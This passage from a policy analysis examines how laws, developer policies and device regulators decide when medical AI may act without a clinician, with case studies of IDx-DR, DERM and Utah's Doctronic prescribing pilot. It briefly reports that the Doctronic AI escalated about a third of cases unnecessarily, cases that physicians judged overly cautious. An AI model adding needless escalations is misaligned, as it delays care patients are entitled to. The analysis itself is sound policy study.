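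Companies in Nevada may not state or imply that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. The words "specifically programmed" appear to exempt general-purpose assistants, provided nobody markets them as therapists.

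Nevada allows for one possible exception, in schools. A public school may not use AI to do a counsellor's mental health work, but the state's education department must write a policy on how counsellors may use AI while counselling pupils. That policy can override the general limits on clinicians, so school counsellors could end up with more freedom to use AI than psychologists in private practice. However, the policy must include a way to examine whether the AI is accurate and effective.

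Utah took a different approach with HB 452, also from 2025, which permits mental health chatbots and regulates them. The chatbot must disclose that it isn't human before a user starts, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users type. It also gains a legal defence if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy has to describe how licensed therapists took part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, how the company tests it before and after release, and how it responds when a user may be in danger. Utah thus wants professionals involved in designing the product but doesn't require them to approve its replies. (Utah's pilots of AI prescribing rest on separate waivers.)

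Tennessee's Public Chapter 647, from 2026, is narrower still. It bars companies from advertising their AI as a qualified mental health professional, but it doesn't prohibit the conversations themselves.

| Law | Can a company offer AI therapy to the public? | What can clinicians do with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | No | Administrative and supplementary support, plus treatment plans that they approve |
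| Nevada AB 406 | No, if the system is specifically programmed for it | Administrative support only |
| Utah HB 452 | Yes, with disclosures and limits on using data | No new limits |
| Tennessee ch. 647 | Not prohibited, but the company may not advertise it as a mental health professional | No new limits |

News reports often call all such laws bans. *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (Adams, 2025) answers with a plain "Yes". In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee is on that list because of a rule about advertising. California isn't, although its *Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025) similarly stops AI products from using titles that imply a health care licence. The list would be shorter if it counted only laws that forbid the service itself, and longer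 if it counted every law about titles. A company that wants to know whether it may launch in Vermont or Colorado needs to read the statute, because a list of bans doesn't show whether the state regulates the company's advertising, its product or its customers' therapists.

### California's veto

California nearly joined Illinois. Senate Bill 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

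The California bill described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* would have stopped companies from offering or advertising therapy by companion chatbot. Its limits on clinicians were close to those in Illinois. Clinicians could have used AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and the bill would have prohibited AI from detecting emotions, making therapeutic decisions or producing treatment plans without professional review.

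Newsom objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that the bill would have let software score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

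The objection has some force. On many depression questionnaires, the software adds up the answers and compares the total with a published cut-off. This task has a clear correct answer, and having a therapist confirm thousands of low scores would take time that clients need. But an answer about suicidal thoughts can matter more than the total, and someone who plays down their symptoms can score low. A narrower bill could have let software handle the clear low scores and required a professional for the rest.

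On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which covers health care generally. When a clinical decision support system (software that advises on care) informs a patient's treatment, the health care provider must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", in the words of the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which is based on the bill's July version. Nonalgorithmic reports that the final law also bars AI from independently performing functions that the state reserves for licensed people, and applies medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

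The duty to preserve judgement protects a doctor's ability to disagree with the software but doesn't require the doctor to examine its advice. A hospital might still comply even if a doctor accepted a hundred recommendations in a row without reading them. The ban on independent performance is stricter. If only licensed people may prescribe, a California clinic presumably can't let software renew a blood pressure prescription before a clinician has approved it.

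In March, the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) opposed the bill unless it was amended, arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and leave them more time for patients. The bill later changed, and the association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records a neutral position on the final version.

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. He said it would have required the Labor Commissioner, who handles workplace complaints, to rule on clinical standards without the necessary expertise. Nurses in California therefore have a stronger claim to independent judgement than before, but no new protection if an employer retaliates against them for using it.

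An earlier California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more selective about when it requires a professional. It covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law doesn't require a professional to sign off on approvals.

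This split makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. It also reduces the number of cases to review.

### What AI developers require of their customers

AI developers set their own limits through usage policies, which customers must accept to use the service. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 has extra requirements for high-risk fields, including health care, law, insurance and finance. When a business uses Anthropic's models to give consumers advice in these fields, a qualified professional must review the content before consumers see it, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. Therapy counts as health care under the policy, but general wellness advice on subjects such as sleep, stress and exercise doesn't.

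OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine and law, without human review. "Appropriate involvement" is looser than Anthropic's wording. It could mean that a doctor approves each answer, but a company might argue that it also covers a doctor who designed the service and reads a sample of its answers.

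Neither policy stops people from asking about their own problems. After OpenAI published its wording, some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI replied that the rule wasn't new and that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. Someone can still describe a rash to ChatGPT and get an answer that no doctor has seen, but a start-up that sells a rash-diagnosis app built on the same model must involve a professional.

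There is some reason to treat the app differently from a general assistant. The app's customers may reasonably assume that a medical company has checked its advice, and the company can afford to hire a dermatologist, while a person asking about their own skin can't. But the medical risk of a wrong answer is much the same, and far more people use general assistants. The policies are contracts between a developer and its customers, and don't have the force of a licensing law. A developer can suspend an account that breaks the rules, but a patient who receives bad advice from the app generally can't enforce them.

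### Do these laws protect patients?

The simplest argument for licensing rules is that people need to know what they are talking to. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, and answers anxious messages with reassurance. A person who used that title without a licence would break the law in most places. A licensed psychologist has trained for years, owes the client confidentiality and can lose the licence for misconduct, none of which is true of the character.

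That argument supports rules about titles and advertising, such as Tennessee's, but it is not enough to justify banning a therapy chatbot that is clearly presented as software. A reasonable argument for a ban is that, by the tests in the previous section, therapy is a poor candidate for autonomy until someone produces good evidence that the software is safe.

The main objection is about access. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Sen. Steve Padilla's office. Padilla, who wrote SB 903, used the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots. The shortage also counts against his bill, because without a chatbot many of these people would face a long wait or get no help. The Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on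 fear* that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment".

A developer would have to show that its product is "safe and effective", and a shortage of therapists doesn't make an untested product safe. The stronger complaint about the Illinois and Nevada laws is that showing this wouldn't lift the ban. Neither statute exempts products that do well in trials, sets an expiry date for the ban or requires a review of it. If a large trial found next year that an AI therapist helped patients as much as human therapists do, the product would still be illegal in both states. An early version of SB 903, a bill before the California Legislature, exempted software consistent with federal guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support, but the exemption depended on the type of product, not on evidence that it helps.

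Bans may also push people towards tools that nobody designed for therapy. Under Nevada's wording, a company can't offer a chatbot that psychologists built and tested for treating depression, but a depressed person can still confide in a general assistant. The ban makes people safer only if the general assistant handles distress at least as well as the specialized chatbot, or if enough people go to a human instead.

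Critics can also point out that professional groups pushed for these laws. The California Legislature's records list associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, along with a health workers' union, among the sponsors of SB 903. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. In Nevada, the state's social workers' association led the campaign for AB 406, and NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* describes the risk as one to public safety and to the integrity of licensed professionals. These groups gain when the law requires a licensed person, so their support is weak evidence that the requirement helps patients. But they also know more than most legislators about how therapy goes wrong. In a statement supporting AB 1979, National Nurses United argues that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients. Researchers can test that claim, and whether it is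 true matters far more to patients than the nurses' motives.

Even supporters of the laws struggle to say where therapy begins. The therapists and developers interviewed in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026) saw a role for AI as a support tool. But helping someone calm down after an argument could be support or treatment, depending on who does it and why. In Illinois the line depends on the purpose and setting of the conversation, and in Nevada on whether a human would need a licence to do the same thing. Anthropic's policy separates mental health from advice about stress.

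Rules about how a company advertises its software are easier to enforce than rules about what the software does, because a regulator can read the company's website. But the company can avoid them by replacing "therapist" with "wellness companion" and leaving the software unchanged. Rules about what the software does are harder to avoid, but they may also apply to a booking assistant that sympathises with someone about an awful week. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a professional only for specific acts, such as diagnosing a disorder, changing a treatment plan or advising someone about medication. Software could then still offer ordinary sympathy.

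## How do medical device regulators let a system act without a clinician?

Medical device laws restrict what companies may sell and are separate from the licensing laws that determine who may treat patients. Under device laws, a company can get permission to sell software that acts without a clinician, but it must request permission for that use and supply evidence to support it.

A company states its product's intended use, which covers what the product does, for which patients, who operates it and with what equipment. If the company claims that its software helps eye specialists read photographs, it needs evidence about specialists using it. If it claims that a medical assistant can take the photographs and the software can give the result, it needs evidence that the software is accurate by itself on photographs taken by people like that assistant.

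Whether a system may act without a clinician depends heavily on its intended use, as two programs that analyse photographs of moles show. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, assessed both. In draft guidance, NICE said hospitals could use DERM on its own, but Moleanalyzer pro only with a dermatologist's review. It later dropped Moleanalyzer pro from the assessment because the program is meant to help a doctor decide on a biopsy, not to sort urgent referrals. A hospital that let Moleanalyzer pro discharge patients would be going beyond its intended use, however accurate it was.

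### IDx-DR, the first authorisation

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist.

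*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how IDx tested its software. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and a cross-sectional scan of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre graded them without seeing the software's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the end.

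IDx set the pass marks in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. The software had to flag at least 85% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

The software passed, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the 85% threshold. In the raw counts, the software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. About one in 23 of the people it cleared therefore had the disease. Most of the cases it missed were less advanced, and it caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and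 colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught only 33% to 73% of cases.

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and those with a history of serious retinal disease or treatment for it, so these results don't cover everyone with diabetes. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, similarly limits the product to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The labelling specifies patients without visual symptoms, and clinics must use one specific model of camera.

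Another 73 people completed the trial but were left out of the main analysis. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the software rejected the images of the other 33 as too poor. Ten of those 33 had the disease. If the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded people, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Nearly half of the 73 had cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with a tenth of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, which is hard to reconcile with its figures showing that 47% of those left out were Black, compared with 28% of those analysed. The FDA dealt with rejected images through the labelling, which tells clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

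The FDA accepted some missed cases because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test could still catch it, and because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year. This is the weakest part of its reasoning. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams, which is the main reason to put the test in primary care. Someone the software wrongly clears may not see a specialist for years, and could also have another eye disease, such as glaucoma, that the software doesn't screen for.

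Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins and found that autonomous screening was associated with more at-risk patients going to eye care. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain some of the association.

Three such systems have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician. The maker of one, LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The company also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The evidence the company needs for a new version depends on what changed. According to Innolitics, when the company updated the user interface, it relied on the 2018 trial and supplied no new clinical data. For a version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per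 eye, it ran a new trial at eight clinics (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

### DERM and the second read

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, has a European CE mark for autonomous use as a Class III device, the highest risk class. When a GP refers someone with suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the mole with a smartphone and magnifying lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the case. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images.

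DERM therefore acts alone only when it gives the all-clear, which is where a mistake does the most harm. California's rule for health insurers does the opposite, letting software approve care but not refuse it. Letting DERM give the all-clear alone has a practical benefit for the NHS, because about 94% of urgent skin referrals turn out not to be skin cancer, so most of the time that software could save is in those cases.

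The CE mark doesn't oblige the NHS to use DERM autonomously. NICE's committee at first wanted more research before any routine use, but its final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. Hospitals should monitor its accuracy and have a health professional review cases from patients with black or brown skin. They should add other safeguards "when necessary", which can include professional review for everyone. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't provide the evidence.

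The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. In one study that NICE considered, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists who saw patients in person caught 94%, but DERM correctly cleared only 45% of the harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77%. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists. NICE concluded that nothing suggested DERM was worse at finding cancer, which is weaker than concluding that it is as good.

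Hospitals can add a "second read", in which a clinician checks the cases DERM would discharge. NICE's outside assessors estimated that this could raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to about 98%. But at two NHS trusts, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges.

These figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Out of 1,000 eligible referrals, about 60 would be cancers, and DERM would miss three. If it clears 42% of harmless lesions, as the company's economic model assumes, it would discharge about 400 people, including those three. Second readers would find about two of the three missed cancers, but would also keep 160 to 200 people in the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. At the company's price of £17 per read, each extra cancer found would cost about £3,800, plus the additional appointments. That might be good value for a melanoma, but the appointments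 would also take dermatologists' time from people with painful conditions such as psoriasis.

DERM's overturned discharges also show that a low agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. Most patients the second readers kept in the pathway had nothing seriously wrong, so discharging them would usually have been correct.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but it doesn't say how many cases that takes. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests an "agreed number" but doesn't specify it.

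Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* interprets local confidence as confidence that staff take good photographs and exclude the right lesions, such as those on the palms or soles. This interpretation is convenient for the company, but it makes sense. A hospital could find out within weeks whether its photographs were blurred, but at three missed cancers per 1,000 referrals, it would need a very long trial period to learn much about DERM's sensitivity.

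For patients with black or brown skin, the second read should stay for the full three years. One of the two comparative studies included no Black patients, and in the other they made up 1%. Skin Analytics' own data shows no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. The company estimates that this rule affects 2% to 4% of patients, so keeping it adds few second reads.

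In March 2026 NICE stopped treating it as essential to have evidence comparing DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists. Evidence on DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy on black or brown skin is still essential. NICE could therefore recommend DERM for routine use without a better direct comparison, even though accuracy is what matters most to a patient no dermatologist has seen.

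All 18 NHS trusts in South East England are adopting DERM from autumn 2026, adding 9 million people to the population it covers (Stanciuc 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Twenty-five trusts already used it. The company's monitoring data shows that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. Ruling out cancer in every urgent referral would be right about 94% of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification of DERM Zero, a version for a standard smartphone. NICE's evidence comes from images taken with the magnifying lens, so it can't be assumed to apply to the new version.

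### When decision support escapes device law

Much clinical software never faces tests like these, because US law doesn't treat it as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains an exemption for software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
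- It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
- It enables that professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR and DERM fail the first condition because they analyse images. A program that recommends renewing a blood pressure prescription might pass, since the FDA doesn't generally count routine readings from separate clinic visits as a pattern. A program that recommends insulin doses from a continuous glucose monitor would fail. If the renewal program sent the prescription itself, it would lose the exemption because it would no longer be advising a professional. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing raise this question for the FDA.

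The fourth condition matters most in deciding how much autonomy to permit. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient group and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten, another law firm, adds that the clinician needs to know relevant facts about the patient and what important information is missing. For a renewal, the screen might show the last three readings, the rule the program applied, and a warning that the patient hasn't had a kidney test since March.

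The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. This is sensible, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act can't review much.

In other respects the 2026 guidance is looser. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation, while the 2022 version was stricter. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without FDA review as a result. When a decision has only one reasonable answer, adding bad options wouldn't help anyone, but a clinician who sees one recommendation and an "accept" button has less reason to think about alternatives.

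Like California's duty to preserve professional judgement, the fourth condition concerns what clinicians can do, not what they actually do. It also isn't clear what reviewing "the basis" means for a large language model. A doctor can compare the model's answer with a guideline, but the reasons the model gives may not be what produced it.

Together, these rules give developers an incentive to keep a clinician nominally in charge. A company that wants its software to act alone may need a trial with hundreds of patients, while a company that has a clinician sign off on the output may need no FDA review. This is reasonable if the clinician catches the errors a trial would have revealed, but otherwise patients have neither a trial nor effective review to protect them.

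### Generative AI for mental health

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the committee discussed, a prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression. In the FDA's later versions of the scenario, the company would sell the chatbot without a prescription, then let it diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved, then extend it to other conditions related to sadness. The FDA also asked about children and adolescents.

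For the prescription version, the committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic disorder can look like depression. It also wanted the patient and clinician to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. Members doubted that trials should compare the chatbot's users with people on a waiting list. Such a trial can show that the chatbot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as other care.

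As the claims widened, the committee asked for more evidence. Members suggested that trials might need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. They wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For young people, they wanted products designed for each age group and large trials run by specialists.

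This advice would set a demanding standard. Comparing an autonomous chatbot with a supervised one is the right test for removing the clinician, but detecting a difference in rare harms such as suicide attempts would take many participants. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the meeting didn't focus on the general-purpose chatbots that many people already use for support.

Gamble (2025) reported in *FDA Explores Generative AI's Role in Mental Health Device Regulation* that no generative AI tool for mental health had FDA approval at the time. None appears to have received it by early December 2026.

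### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, companies that sell autonomous medical devices will also have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* lists 13 certified systems for diabetic eye disease, including IDx-DR. The Act doesn't bind NHS hospitals in England.

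Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

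None of this requires a clinician to approve each decision. The Act does require prior review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators evidently could have required prior review for medical devices too, and chose not to.

A clinic using an autonomous eye test could therefore probably comply if a named doctor tracked the referral rate, checked a sample of results and could switch the system off. But overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". If nobody looks at a case until after the patient has gone home, the doctor has to call the patient back to reverse the decision, which is adequate only for slow diseases such as retinopathy.

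Courts won't settle such questions soon, because the duty doesn't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as triaging emergency patients, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, autonomous devices must still meet the EU's medical device rules, and the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions apply. A hospital that signs a three-year contract today will still be using the system when Article 14 takes effect, so the contract should specify who monitors the system and who can stop it.

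## How is Utah removing physician review from AI prescribing in stages?

Device regulators usually want evidence before software acts alone. Utah lets companies gather that evidence on real patients, with physicians checking every case at first and fewer cases later. Doctronic, a telehealth company, was the first to try this with prescription renewals. In June 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal in Doctronic's pilot before it went to the pharmacy, although PHTI described the pilot as having no human involvement.

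### What the state agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The signed version is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

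Under the agreement, the Division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. If the AI follows an agreed workflow, the Division treats it as meeting several telehealth rules, such as the one on documenting a patient's history. The Division also won't discipline a clinician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient.

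Under that last waiver, the Division has promised not to enforce some licensing standards against the person whose name is on the prescription. Yet the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does, and that the licensing standards for those professionals are "untouched". A patient who is harmed can still sue, because the agreement doesn't waive anyone's right to compensation. It also leaves privacy law and federal law in force.

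The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and vitamins. The list doesn't include controlled substances, insulin or the blood thinner warfarin, but it does include two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, until the state removed it. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients may have only a "limited number" of renewals before they must see a clinician, but the agreement doesn't specify the number.

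To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. The patient also answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software approves the renewal. The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

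A case can reach a physician in three ways. The system escalates it if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any time. Pharmacists can ask a Doctronic physician about a renewal, and the company must tell them which renewals came from AI. Once prior review ends, the pharmacist will be the only professional likely to see a renewal before the patient takes the tablets.

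Doctronic must report to the office every month on how many requests its AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That requirement is a weak safeguard on its own, because a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company that renewed their apixaban. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

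### Three phases and no pass marks

The signed agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

- Phase one: physicians review every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy (prior review).
- Phase two: physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards (retrospective review).
- Phase three: physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month (sampled review), along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of outcomes.

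Each phase has benchmarks. Phase one measures the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these, so it doesn't specify how often physicians must agree with the AI before prior review can end.

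After the 250 cases are finished, the office still has to approve the move to phase two. But without a published standard, nobody outside the office can tell how strict a test it applied. Its FAQ describes a more demanding process, in which a tool "ordinarily" has to meet a numeric agreement rate before physicians check less, but Doctronic's agreement, as signed, doesn't include a required rate.

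The signed agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients in total, though Dinsmore described a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has since amended the agreement so that each medication group advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in it. The state also removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the drug list, which has nine classes. If these classes are the medication groups, physicians will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group moves on.

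This is a real improvement, because 250 renewals made up mostly of statins would have shown little about blood thinners. Small groups will also stay under prior review for longer. The anticoagulant and antiplatelet class has only five drugs, so it will probably fill up slowly. But some groups are very broad. Inflammation and pain includes both cetirizine, a common hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious problems in long-term use. Doctronic could qualify to renew prednisone without prior review after handling mostly hay fever. (How much 250 cases can prove even about one drug is a question for the next section.)

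Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases. But the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case, and the amendment that the office describes doesn't change this. The difference matters to patients because a 10% sample would miss most of the AI's errors.

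### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as overdue blood tests. The physician who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually thought the extra information wasn't necessary. In total, at least one of the two physicians considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

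Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of those recommendations and question 65, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The first physician would agree with the AI in about 85% of all cases, which is lower than any of the headline figures for renewals. Most of the disagreements would be over unnecessary escalations, which delay a patient's tablets but are less worrying than wrong approvals.

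The 97% figure overstates agreement. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, so this review could raise the figure but not lower it. If someone had also re-examined the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

All these percentages have other limitations. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and Doctronic wants the pilot to advance. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, a physician reading its notes would have no reason to suspect that the patient was falling.

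*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, which suggests that some of the 9% were ordinary differences of opinion. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic rated the risk in early disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so it is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. An outside security test also found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office thinks they are unlikely to harm typical users.

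Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it too cautious. That may well be sensible, but the physicians' earlier reviews would then be of an older version of the software. The agreement's phases include no provision for restarting the count after such a change.

Doctronic also has a commercial incentive to favor tuning that reduces escalation. A physician's time costs money, and the company can hardly make much from a $4 renewal that a physician has to handle. The office's FAQ nevertheless claims that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

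### How would Doctronic do under the other agreements?

Legion Health's agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's does not. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI may renew maintenance drugs for mental health, such as common antidepressants, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

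A physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests in advance, and agreement must be above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must be above 99% before the company can move to monthly random samples. If every case counts equally, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

Doctronic's published results would fail both tests. At 91% agreement, 250 recommended renewals would produce 22 or 23 disagreements. Even at the more generous figure of 97%, there would be seven or eight, and about 30 in the next 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because Legion's drug list is much narrower, and a request for more information might not count as a disagreement under the terms of Legion's agreement.

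The case for a 98% pass mark is less clear. If physicians agree with each other only about as often as they agree with Doctronic's AI, the rule requires software to agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Legion might manage this in simple cases, but it might also be tempted to undercount disagreements, for example by recording a request for a blood test as a comment. A very high pass mark is useful only if someone independent decides what counts as agreement.

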